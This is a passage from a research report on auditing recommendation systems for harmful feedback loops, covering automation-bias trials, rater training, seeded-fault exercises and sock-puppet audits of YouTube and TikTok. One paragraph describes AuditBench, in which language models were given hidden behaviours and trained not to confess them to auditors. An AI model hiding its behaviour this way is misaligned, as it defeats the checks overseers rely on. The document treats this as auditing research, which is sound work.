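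People kept making these errors even when the data were easier to read, the setting was more familiar or they had more reason to try hard. Cronin and colleagues concluded that trouble with graphs, missing background knowledge and low motivation did not fully explain the errors. People seemed to assume that a total should follow the same pattern as the flow into it.

This assumption could cause trouble in an audit, because a viewing history is also a running total. Here is an invented example in which a user starts with 20 dieting videos in her history, and 10 old entries expire each week:

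| Week | Dieting videos finished | Entries expired | Dieting videos in history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 |

Each week's total is the previous total plus the videos finished, minus the entries that expired. Her viewing falls from the second week, but the total in her history keeps rising until the third. If the model relies on that total, its estimate of her interest will grow while she is losing interest. A clinician who saw only the weekly viewing figures might conclude that the problem was already fading. The service could prevent this error by also plotting the total, which is safer than expecting the clinician to work it out.

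### How well the results transfer to audits

No participant in these experiments had to find a recommendation loop, and most judged single cases. An audit should be easier in some ways, because its clinicians can take their time and discuss difficult cases after rating them independently. Yi and colleagues allowed a minute for each image, but the median reading took 3 seconds both with and without AI. More time would probably help auditors, but only if the form or procedure gives them a reason to use it.

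Seeing many cases together should help more. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. A later evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they had no good way to judge the model's overall performance. An auditor with a random sample and the patients' outcomes could have estimated both figures. She would also know to look for faults, which should lead her to flag more real ones but probably raise more false alarms too.

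Real faults are rare, which makes them harder for an auditor to notice than the faults in these experiments. Jabbour and colleagues made half of the models' predictions biased, and 30 per cent of the suggestions in the main mammogram set were wrong. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious. If only 1 per cent of trajectories contain a harmful loop, an auditor may read dozens of sound ones in a row and start to expect the next to be sound too. Seeing the case before the model's advice would reduce the pressure to agree, but it would not make rare faults easier to recognise.

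An expert can usually diagnose the disease from an ear image, but can rarely tell from a trajectory alone whether there is a feedback loop. Clinicians would therefore probably be worse at identifying loops than the experiments on faulty advice suggest, even if careful auditors would be better at spotting harmful recommendations.

Sterman's players had to act before they could see the effects of their earlier orders. Auditors have an easier task in this respect, because they read the whole sequence afterwards and can see a delayed effect next to its possible cause. The accumulation problems are closer to an audit because people had all the relevant data. They still made mistakes, which is a reason to expect auditors to have difficulty with trajectories, although the shop example involved no feedback, since customers' behaviour did not depend on how full the shop was.

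People overseeing real systems often have less information than participants had in these experiments. Kennedy and colleagues describe the research on human oversight of recommendation systems as growing but not yet mature. They note that teachers usually see what a system has done only afterwards, through dashboards, summary reports or assessments. A teacher with a dashboard of final scores has time to think, but she cannot see which exercises the system withheld or how a pupil's early mistakes changed the later ones. Even if she understood feedback well, she would probably do worse than an auditor with the full trajectory.

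## Experiments on training people to find faults

In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, people followed a model's advice even though they knew the model was biased. Many people also misjudge how a total accumulates, even with all the figures in front of them. A course might help with both. No published experiment seems to have trained people to find recommendation loops, but there is evidence on general AI courses, on training people to rate performance, and on audits of models with planted faults.

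### What a general course on AI leaves undone

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

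Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the score is an average over all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the cases where they appeared, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of those three cases. The loss was probably larger among those who read the recommendations, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

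The trial cannot show what effect the course had, because all the participants had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. But it does show that physicians were still fairly easy to mislead after 20 hours of general instruction, including some on critical evaluation.

Trained physicians can also make too little use of good advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with similar training diagnosed up to six cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4 per cent, and those using only conventional resources scored 42.6 per cent. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. A course that only made people more suspicious might protect them from bad advice but also lead them to reject more good advice. In an audit, greater suspicion would raise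 both sensitivity and the number of false alarms.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested giving physicians help while they were making a diagnosis in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. The treatment group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour that combined evaluations by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

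The physicians did not have to become better at finding errors, since the colours showed them where to look. It is hard to think of an equivalent for feedback loops. Three language models can compare a diagnosis with the symptoms, but they can't infer from a trajectory what the service would have recommended to the same person after a different start. Auditors therefore need more specific training in what evidence to ask for.

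### Practising against agreed ratings

According to *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing clinical skills, clinical supervisors who watch the same consultation often rate it differently whatever form they use, partly because they attend to different things and apply different standards. Frame-of-reference training is meant to give raters a common standard. The trainer explains each quality to be rated and describes good and bad examples of it. The raters then practise on examples and find out how far their ratings were from the agreed ones.

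Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared frame-of-reference training with warning raters about common errors, teaching them the categories on the form, and teaching them to observe behaviour. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, reviewed more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, though some measures of accuracy improve more than others. One of the largest gains was in Borman's differential accuracy, which roughly measures whether a rater puts people in the right order on each quality. A clinician who rated every feed one point too harshly could still do well on it. Correct ordering would be useful in an audit because the second-stage reviewers could begin with the feeds she found most worrying.

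In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023) recruited 36 physical therapists who had never examined students. The therapists watched videos of an actor playing a student who tests a patient's hip strength, and scored the student on 15 items, each from 0 to 2. Half of them then had two 90-minute online sessions of discussion and feedback, while the others studied the scoring chart by themselves. The table gives the average kappa between each therapist's scores and the correct ones.

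| Therapists | Before | Just after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trained | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| All self-study | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Trained, started below 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Self-study, started below 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Trained, started at 0.6 or above | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Self-study, started at 0.6 or above | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Across all 36 therapists, the difference in improvement between the groups was not statistically significant. It was significant among the weaker raters, but the stronger ones gained nothing. The result after a month is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers reused three earlier videos. The trained group had discussed two of them during the course, so some therapists may have remembered the answers.

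Other trials found no benefit. The review *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes a study by Weitz and colleagues in which 21 physicians scored videos of 242 medical students. A 90-minute workshop made the raters stricter but not measurably more accurate. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to training or no training before they rated trainees tying surgical knots, and also found no significant effect.

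The difference may depend on what happens in the sessions. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) tested the parts of the method in *Rater training* separately, with a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, especially when raters got feedback on it. Teaching the standards made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate. So a lecture on dieting content might raise a clinical panel's kappa while its members still missed the same harmful "recovery" videos.

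Handing out a checklist is probably not enough either. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who work with search dogs, found that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some raters. It suggests letting them discuss and see examples of each level. Auditors who received only the earlier table of traces might likewise know that concentration has innocent explanations but fail to recognise one in a log.

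### Planted faults and immediate feedback

Seeded cases have known right answers, so people can practise on them and get feedback. At some airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then tells the screener whether she caught them. Radiologists can practise on test sets of images whose diagnoses later evidence has confirmed. In both cases people learn how they did soon after answering, while an auditor who reads real trajectories may never find out.

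Blind auditing exercises extend this from single cases to whole models. One team plants a fault, and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. Recent exercises have mostly tested software auditors, so they provide little evidence of how well clinicians would do, but they are useful for designing the test.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model sent queries to 24 clinical prediction models with planted flaws and audited each one three times. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs. The three misses were all on one model, in which the effect of a risk factor on predicted death was reversed, and this was the weakest of the planted reversals. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the researchers treated the results as 24 observations, which gives an interval from 80 to 99 per cent for the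 detection rate. Similarly, a trainee who finds the loop in ten logs generated with the same settings may have shown little more than that she can recognise one loop.

The successful runs also listed a median of four problems each. A longer list is more likely to include the planted flaw, so a fair test has to count the wrong suspicions too. The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs, which suggests that the auditor was doing more than guessing widely.

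The kind of fault also affects the score. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 language models with hidden behaviours and trained them in several ways not to admit to these. Audits succeeded more often when a model had learned its behaviour from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. Better training against confession also made audits harder. A high score on one kind of planted fault is therefore weak evidence of a high score on another.

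Whoever designs an exercise also needs to check that the fault is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 passed. Without a similar check in a course for auditors, a trainee might lose marks for failing to find a feedback loop that did not exist.

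Worked examples can help people get started, but they can also make their reports less original. In the WeAudit trial by Deng and colleagues, users could look through 50 examples from earlier expert audits. Those who viewed more examples reported more problems per prompt they tried, with a correlation of 0.77. However, the trial had no control group, and keen users may both read more examples and report more problems. Users who viewed many examples also often submitted close variations on them. Comparing outputs seems to have encouraged users to discover more problems on their own. One user thought the images of Pakistani people looked fine until they saw the better images the system produced of Indian people.

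### Why reviewers miss rare faults

People searching for targets tend to miss a larger share of them when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. One cause is that people stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything. Another is that they need stronger evidence before they report a target, which can be sensible when targets are rare.

Suppose each trajectory gives a clinician an impression of how suspicious it is. For sound trajectories these impressions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and for faulty ones the mean is d. She flags everything above a threshold c. If she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and a share p of trajectories is faulty, the best threshold is

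c = d/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p]/d.

With d = 2, the results are:

| Share of trajectories that are faulty | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The clinician in the last row can tell faulty trajectories from sound ones as well as the clinician in the first. She misses nine faults in ten because she treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and sound trajectories outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1. Real reviewers don't calculate a threshold like this, but the example shows why a score from a course in which half the logs contain a loop may greatly overstate performance in an audit.

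It also suggests two remedies. One is to tell panel members that misses are worse than false alarms, which is reasonable if a second stage will check every flag. If the clinician counted a miss as 11 times as bad, she would use the same threshold at a fault rate of 1 per cent as she otherwise would at 10 per cent, and her sensitivity would rise from 10 to 46 per cent.

The panel can also add seeded cases to the audit itself. In a sample of 300 trajectories with 3 real faults, 30 seeded cases would raise the share of faulty trajectories to 10 per cent and add 25 hours of reading, at 50 minutes each. The clinician's sensitivity on these cases would apply to audits with a similar mix, but it would probably be lower if the panel later stopped seeding. The panel has to remove the seeded cases before estimating how common faults are on the service.

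### A proposed course for loop auditors

Nobody has tested the course below as a whole. It combines the methods with the best evidence and adapts them to feedback loops.

1. Trainees study the table of traces with one worked log for each trace and one for its innocent explanation. This part should be short, since explanation seems to do less for accuracy than practice.
2. They practise reading exposure beside clicks. For each log they write down whether the clicks, the displays or the clicks per display changed, and plot running totals such as the number of dieting videos in a user's history.
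3. They work through paired logs that look the same on the surface, although only one contains a loop. They commit to an answer for each before the trainer reveals which is which.
4. For every log they suspect, they name the comparison that would settle the matter and say what result would change their minds. "Look at more data" earns no credit.
5. They take a scored test on new logs without feedback until the end. Loops are much rarer here than in the practice sessions.
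6. They take another test after a month and then every few months, always with new logs. In ordinary audits, seeded cases provide further checks between tests.

Half of the practice logs could contain a feedback loop, because trainees learn little from a long run of logs without one. The test needs a lower share, but a realistic 1 per cent would be impractical, because a test with 20 loops would then require 2,000 logs, or more than 300 hours of work at 10 minutes each. At 10 per cent, the same test would require 200 logs and about 33 hours, which a group could spread over several weeks.

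### A paired case with small numbers

Suppose a maths app offers pupils hard and easy exercises, and a teacher's dashboard shows how many hard ones each pupil solved. Ana and Ben both solved 5 in the first week, then 4, 3 and 2 in the following weeks. A teacher in training sees only these figures at first and writes down what she thinks is happening. Many teachers would probably say that both pupils are struggling and that the app should give them easier exercises.

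The trainer then adds the number of hard exercises the app offered:

| Week | Solved by each pupil | Offered to Ana | Ana's success rate | Offered to Ben | Ben's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 50% | 10 | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 50% | 10 | 30% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 10 | 20% |

Ben has a real difficulty, or perhaps the exercises are getting harder. The app kept offering him 10 a week while his results got worse, so there is no sign that his results affected the offers. Ana is as good at hard exercises as she was at the start, but she solves fewer of them because the app offers her fewer.

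In the simulator, the app offers Ana twice as many hard exercises as she solved the week before, minus two. She solved 5 in the first week, so the app offered 8 in the second. She solved half of those, so it offered 6 in the third. If she keeps solving half, it will offer none in the sixth week, and the log will then contain no new evidence that she can do them.

The trainee doesn't know this rule, and the table does not prove that there is one. The school may have scheduled fewer hard exercises for the whole class before the holidays, which would give Ana exactly the same log. The trainee therefore has to name a comparison. A good answer would be to take pupils with records like Ana's, give a randomly chosen half of them four extra hard exercises in the first week, and see what the app offers both halves afterwards. If all these pupils solve half of what they get, the two explanations predict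 different numbers of hard exercises:

| Week | Loop, no extra | Loop, four extra in week 1 | Timetable, no extra | Timetable, four extra in week 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Under the loop, four extra exercises in one week lead to four extra in every later week shown, while under the timetable the difference disappears at once. The trainer now reveals the result for Ana's class, and the trainee explains anything she got wrong and answers a separate question about harm. A pupil who solves half of the hard exercises might well benefit from more of them, and a teacher can judge this better than an engineer.

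A harder version of the exercise replaces Ben with a pupil whose offers follow a timetable, though both the offers and the results match Ana's week by week. Nobody could tell these two logs apart by reading them. The right answer for both is "cannot tell", together with the comparison. Trainees need some pairs like this, or they may come to believe that they can find the answer in any log if they study it long enough.

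### How to score the course

Sensitivity alone would reward people for flagging everything. Suppose a trainee flags 60 per cent of the loops and 5 per cent of the sound logs before the course, and 80 and 15 per cent afterwards. The first figure has improved a good deal. To see whether she can tell the logs apart any better, use the bell-curve model again and estimate d:

d = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate),

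where z converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations from the mean. Before the course, d is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. Afterwards it is 0.84 + 1.04, which is also about 1.9. The course has made her less strict about what she flags, much as the workshop in Weitz and colleagues' study made raters stricter, and has taught her nothing about recognising a loop. A panel could have got the same change by telling her to flag more.

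Trainees need a separate score for logs from which nobody could tell whether there is a fault. This score is the share of those logs for which the trainee both withholds judgement and names a comparison that would settle the question. Counting "cannot tell" as a miss would teach people to guess.

The test should include some kinds of loop that the course did not cover, which Pagan and colleagues' classification can help identify. If trainees practise on loops that run through viewing histories and training data, the test could include one that runs through outcomes, such as the radiotherapy model whose accuracy rose as patients died. A trainee who has learned to look only for rising display counts will miss it.

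To learn whether the course works, researchers would need to randomly assign people to the course or to the same number of hours reading about feedback loops. The experiment need not be very large. Suppose the course raises average sensitivity from 60 to 75 per cent, true sensitivity varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each person is tested on 20 different loops. About 16 people in each group would then give roughly an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. The main test should come at least a month after the course and use only new logs, to avoid the weakness in Watari and colleagues' follow-up.

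Retests are less useful for judging individuals, because a drop from finding 8 of 10 loops to finding 6 could easily be chance. It makes more sense to pool the whole panel's results, or add up each person's results on seeded cases over a year.

### Do trainees just learn the simulator's habits?

Trainees could learn regularities in a simulator that real services may lack. In the case of Ana and Ben, the rule "flag the log if the offers change" always gives the right answer. A trainee who learned this rule would do very well on similar pairs, but would also flag every real service that changed its timetable, whether or not it had a feedback loop.

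There is some evidence that people absorb this kind of error. Vicente and colleagues (2025) asked people to classify simulated tissue samples for a fictitious disease. One group had advice from an AI system that was always wrong about one type of sample and accurate about the rest. When this group later worked without the AI, they still made more errors on that type than people who had never had the advice. The comparison is loose because a simulator's quirks are not advice. But people without the AI made fewer of these errors from the start, so participants could check the advice to some extent by looking at the samples. Trainees would find a simulator harder to check, because they would rarely have real logs with known answers to compare it with.

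As a precaution, designers can try simple rules on the test before giving it to people. If "flag any log in which displays rise" scores 90 per cent, they should add logs of loops with steady displays and fault-free logs with rising displays until the rule does no better than chance. They should also build the practice logs with several simulators that make different assumptions about users, and keep one simulator back for the test. A large drop in scores on the unfamiliar simulator would mean that trainees had learned patterns specific to the other simulators.

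Neither precaution helps with a fault that all the simulators share. If none of their simulated users ever gets bored and leaves, trainees will not learn what a loop looks like when the users it harms disappear from the data. To learn that, they need real logs in which it is known whether a loop exists. An operator could produce some by boosting randomly chosen items for a week and recording whether the extra displays persist afterwards. The boost would have to be harmless, so it might be acceptable for songs or maths exercises but not for videos about dieting. Clinicians who audit a dieting feed may therefore have to practise on real loops from a subject they know less well, and it is unclear how much of the skill would carry over.

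## Researchers' audits of live recommendation feeds

An operator can test for a loop by boosting random items, but outside researchers can experiment on a live service only as users. They usually open accounts and have scripts operate them, a method known as a sock-puppet audit. Because the researchers write the scripts, they know everything each account watched, so they can measure how a viewing history changes the recommendations. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) recommends this method for the audits that EU law requires of large platforms.

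### How to run an audit with scripted accounts

1. Create accounts that have no history and are alike except for the characteristic under study. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once and ran them all from computers inside the country.
2. Give each account a history by having it search for chosen terms and watch chosen videos. Before measuring anything else, the researchers behind *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) looked at the accounts' feeds to check that TikTok had picked up the intended political leanings.
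3. Record what the service recommends, and in what order.
4. Label the recorded videos, either by hand or with a classifier.
5. Compare the results with those of control accounts that had a different history. Each script needs several accounts, as KInIT advises. In a pilot for *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021), repeated runs with the same settings had only about 70 per cent of their recommended videos in common.

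The accounts also have to pass as human. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of the video apps Douyin and Kwai, warns that platforms easily flag crude artificial accounts, which then collect unrepresentative data.

Expert judgement matters most in the second and fourth steps and in reading the results. A script that simulates a depressed teenager depends on assumptions about what such a teenager searches for and which videos she lingers on, and a clinician could make better assumptions than an engineer. Defining labels also requires judgement. Tomlein and colleagues, for example, counted videos that mock a conspiracy theory as debunking it, although mockery may not persuade a believer.

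### Into a misinformation bubble and out again

Tomlein and colleagues tested five conspiracy theories in March 2021, ten times each. In every run, an account watched 40 videos promoting the theory and then 40 debunking it, watching each video for up to 30 minutes. After every second video, the account ran five searches, waiting 20 minutes after each so that one search would not affect the next.

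The researchers labelled 2,914 videos themselves and found that 244 promoted misinformation. They first tested their agreement on videos from an earlier study, reaching a kappa of 0.815 among themselves and 0.688 with that study's labels. After that, usually only one person labelled each video, and a second checked the doubtful ones. The test videos had served as clear examples of promoting or debunking misinformation, so agreement on ordinary recommendations may have been lower.

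A promoting video scored 1, a neutral one 0 and a debunking one −1. The table shows the average score of the top ten recommendations beside the video that was playing.

| Topic | Start | After promoting videos | After debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
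| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

Recommendations got significantly worse only on 9/11 and vaccines after the videos promoting misinformation. In the 9/11 runs, the share of recommendations promoting misinformation rose from 14 to 43 per cent. Search results showed no such effect. Debunking videos then significantly improved the recommendations on every topic except the moon landing.

The scores in the last column may have improved because the current video had changed, rather than because YouTube had changed its estimate of these users. Those recommendations appeared beside debunking videos, and the earlier ones beside promoting videos. If YouTube mostly matches the sidebar to the current video, the scores would improve even if it made no use of the user's history. *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2022), a follow-up that added automatic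 labels, gives some support to this explanation. Misinformation fell suddenly when the accounts switched to debunking videos, which suggests that recommendations depend strongly on context. The home page is a better place to look for the effect of a long history, since no video is playing there.

These accounts also watched the same list of videos whatever YouTube recommended. The audit tested how viewing affects recommendations, but no feedback loop could form because the recommendations did not change what the accounts watched.

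### What people would have watched anyway

An auditor who blames a recommender for what people watch needs to know what they would have watched without it. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who clicks on a recommended hat while looking at winter gloves. Simply counting clicks would attribute the visit to the recommender, but she might have searched for a hat anyway.

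For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) took the viewing histories of 125 YouTube users from a panel of US desktop users. They deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched, while the others followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation in the sidebar or choosing at random from the home page. With repetitions, this produced 1,304 trajectories.

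The researchers scored how partisan each video was and calculated

preference = score of the person's own videos − score of the rule-following account's videos.

A positive value means the person watched more partisan material than the recommender would have supplied. The difference was small for centrist users, but for far-right viewers it was positive on average and grew with how much far-right material they watched. Following the recommender blindly would therefore have made far-right viewers' viewing more moderate.

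In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist user would watch. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the home page after 90. A longer far-right history delayed the change on the home page but made no difference to the sidebar. This fits the suspicion that the sidebar in the earlier audit mostly reflected recent viewing.

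Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences. But the real users could also see YouTube's recommendations while watching the second 60 videos, and had presumably seen many more before then. The formula's estimate of preference therefore includes any influence the recommender had already had. The experiment is good evidence that heavy partisan viewers watch more partisan content than the recommender alone would lead them to from that point. It does not show what they would have watched, or wanted to watch, on a YouTube without recommendations.

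The audit has smaller limitations too. The accounts went through months of viewing in two or three days, the partisan scores applied to whole channels, and about a fifth of the videos had no score. The results also come from after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce the viewing of borderline content.

### TikTok accounts that respond to their feeds

More recent audits use a language model to choose what to watch as the videos appear. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. Half began by searching for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half for requests for help, such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day in one of three ways. Engaged accounts watched mental-health videos for an extra 25 seconds, avoidant accounts watched all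 other videos for an extra 25 seconds, and passive accounts watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds.

Mental-health videos made up about 45 per cent of the feed for engaged accounts, 16 to 20 per cent for passive ones and 11 to 13 per cent for avoidant ones. The opening search had little effect on these shares. Engaged accounts that started with a search for help got more supportive than harmful videos, and the reverse was true of those that started with a search expressing distress. All groups still received some potentially harmful material.

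The evidence that watching affects recommendations is convincing because the differences are so large. The result about help-seeking is much weaker, since it depends on five accounts in each group and on fairly unreliable labels. Jamie and colleagues also infer that a single search has a lasting effect, because mental-health videos never disappeared from the feeds. But every account had made such a search, so there was no control to show how many of these videos a new user would see anyway. Even the avoidant accounts watched each mental-health video for about 7 seconds, because the software needed that long to identify it, so the audit did not test what happens when someone swipes away at once.

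Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, did record a baseline. Their accounts posed as people aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. Some only scrolled, while others scrolled, searched for harmful terms and scrolled again. Between 35 and 56 per cent of the search results were harmful, which was 1.5 to 7.5 times the baseline in ten of the twelve combinations of country and age. The increase was temporary, so a lasting effect from one search seems less likely, though the two audits used different searches and definitions of harm.

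A third TikTok audit, the 68-account KInIT study mentioned earlier, suggests that the feed does not reinforce all interests equally (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*). The accounts fully watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched their assigned topic and opinion. TikTok personalised feeds much more strongly for cooking than for most of the polarising topics, and steered accounts interested in vaccines or climate change towards neutral videos. The exception was US politics, where the feed strongly reinforced the interest and drifted towards videos opposing right-wing politics, whereas earlier audits had found a drift to the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US may explain the change.

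### Who labels the videos

| Audit | Who or what labelled the videos | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tomlein and colleagues | The researchers | Kappa 0.815 between labellers on the earlier study's videos |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Software, by channel | Over 80% agreement with paid online workers |
| Jamie and colleagues | A language model | F1 of 77% for mental-health content and 65% for harm, against one person on 100 videos |
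| Saffari and Pierri | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kappa 0.42 against native speakers on 300 videos |
| Pecher and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 95 to 98% accuracy on topic and 90 to 100% on opinion, on a set of 350 videos |

F1 combines the share of flagged videos that were correctly flagged with the share of relevant videos that the model flagged. None of these checks tested whether a clinician would agree that a video was harmful, and clinicians and child-development specialists seem to be rare among the labellers of feed audits. Their absence matters more for "toxic positivity", one of Jamie and colleagues' categories of harm, than for flat-earth videos, because the same cheerful message might help one patient and distress another.

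At a kappa of 0.42, if the model and the native speakers each called half of the videos harmful, they would disagree on 29 of every 100. That much disagreement makes it unwise to rely heavily on Saffari and Pierri's finding that 48.6 per cent of the videos shown to passive accounts set up as 19-year-olds in Italy were harmful.

Even a highly accurate model can overstate how common a topic is in a feed. The test videos for GPT-4.1 came partly from obvious searches such as "proof earth is flat", which probably made them easier to classify than videos in an ordinary feed. The model was 95 per cent accurate at identifying vaccine videos, and all its errors on topics were false positives. Suppose a quarter of the test videos were about vaccines and every error was another video mislabelled as a vaccine video. The model would then have mislabelled about 7 per cent of the other videos. At that rate,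 in a feed where 5 per cent of videos were about vaccines, it would label about 11 per cent as vaccine videos.

Such errors can also create a feedback loop inside the audit. If the model mislabels ordinary motivational videos as mental-health content, an engaged account will watch them for longer, TikTok will recommend more of them, and the model's labels will show mental-health content rising. A clinician could catch this by reviewing a random sample of the trajectories, including videos the model labelled irrelevant. At 40 videos a day for a week, each trajectory has only about 280 videos.

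Researchers can also study real people's feeds. *Blurring the Boundaries* set out to test whether recovery posts and posts promoting eating disorders occurred together in the same users' feeds. With this method, researchers don't have to invent a patient, but they can't control what the person watched before.

### Why some audits find narrowing and others find choice

Many of the apparent contradictions come from comparing the feed with different things. Here is an invented example in which all the audits observe the same feed:

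| | Partisan videos |
|---|---|
| A new account's feed | 5% |
| The feed after a month of partisan viewing | 30% |
| What the person chooses to watch | 60% |

An auditor who compares the second row with the first will correctly report that the feed became six times as partisan. A counterfactual audit compares the second row with the third, and from that an auditor will also correctly report that the recommender is a moderating influence.

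Scripted accounts are good at producing narrow feeds because, like the simulated users described earlier, they never get bored and leave. An engaged account lingers on its 200th video about depression just as it did on its first. The audit by Jamie and colleagues contains a complete feedback loop, since the feed determines what the account can watch and its viewing changes the feed, but the researchers programmed how the account responded to videos. Their results show what TikTok does for somebody who behaves that way, but not how many people do.

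Timing and equipment also affect the results. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* found "rabbit holes" on TikTok with automated accounts in 2021, but Finnish researchers who repeated the experiment later that year did not. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reran older audits and found that the overall findings changed significantly. The team had to keep adapting its code as the platform changed. Most TikTok audits have used the website, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which developed a method for the mobile app that most people use.

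### Why control accounts hide loops through training

These audits provide good evidence that a service can adapt an account's recommendations to its viewing history within days or even a single session. They provide almost no evidence about feedback loops that run through model training, where many users' behaviour changes the model that everyone gets. Tomlein and colleagues ran their audits for about five days per topic, and Pecher and colleagues ran theirs for at most 16 days. Outsiders do not know whether the platform retrained its model in that time, and a few dozen accounts would hardly affect the training data even if it did.

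Longer runs would not solve the problem, because retraining affects the control accounts too. Suppose dieting videos make up 24 per cent of the feed for accounts that watch them and 4 per cent for controls. Over the next year, the model learns from millions of completed views to recommend them more often to everybody, and the figures rise to 28 and 8 per cent. The difference is still 20 points, so an audit that reports only the difference will miss the change.

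Researchers could notice the rise by repeating the audit and comparing the control accounts over time, but they would still have to explain it, because a change in what people upload can look the same from outside as a change in the model. Tomlein and colleagues compared their results with a similar audit from 2019 and found significantly worse results for vaccines, in both search and recommendations. They suspected that new content about COVID-19 was partly responsible. Their results for chemtrails also included a new song by Lana Del Rey with the word in its title.

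The operator could separate the two with the comparison described earlier, between copies of the model trained on different data, if it also assigned users to the copies at random. Platforms can run experiments on this scale. AlgorithmWatch describes one with several million users, published by Twitter in 2021, which showed that Twitter's timeline algorithm favoured right-wing parties in six of the seven countries studied. The experiment measured what the algorithm promoted, but Twitter would also have had to vary the training data to find out whether the algorithm had learned this from the effects of its own earlier recommendations.

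## Audits of large platforms required by EU law

With only a few dozen accounts, outside researchers cannot tell whether retraining has changed everyone's feed. An auditor with a legal right to the operator's data might be able to. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) creates such a right for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which it classes as "very large". Three of its articles matter most for feedback loops:

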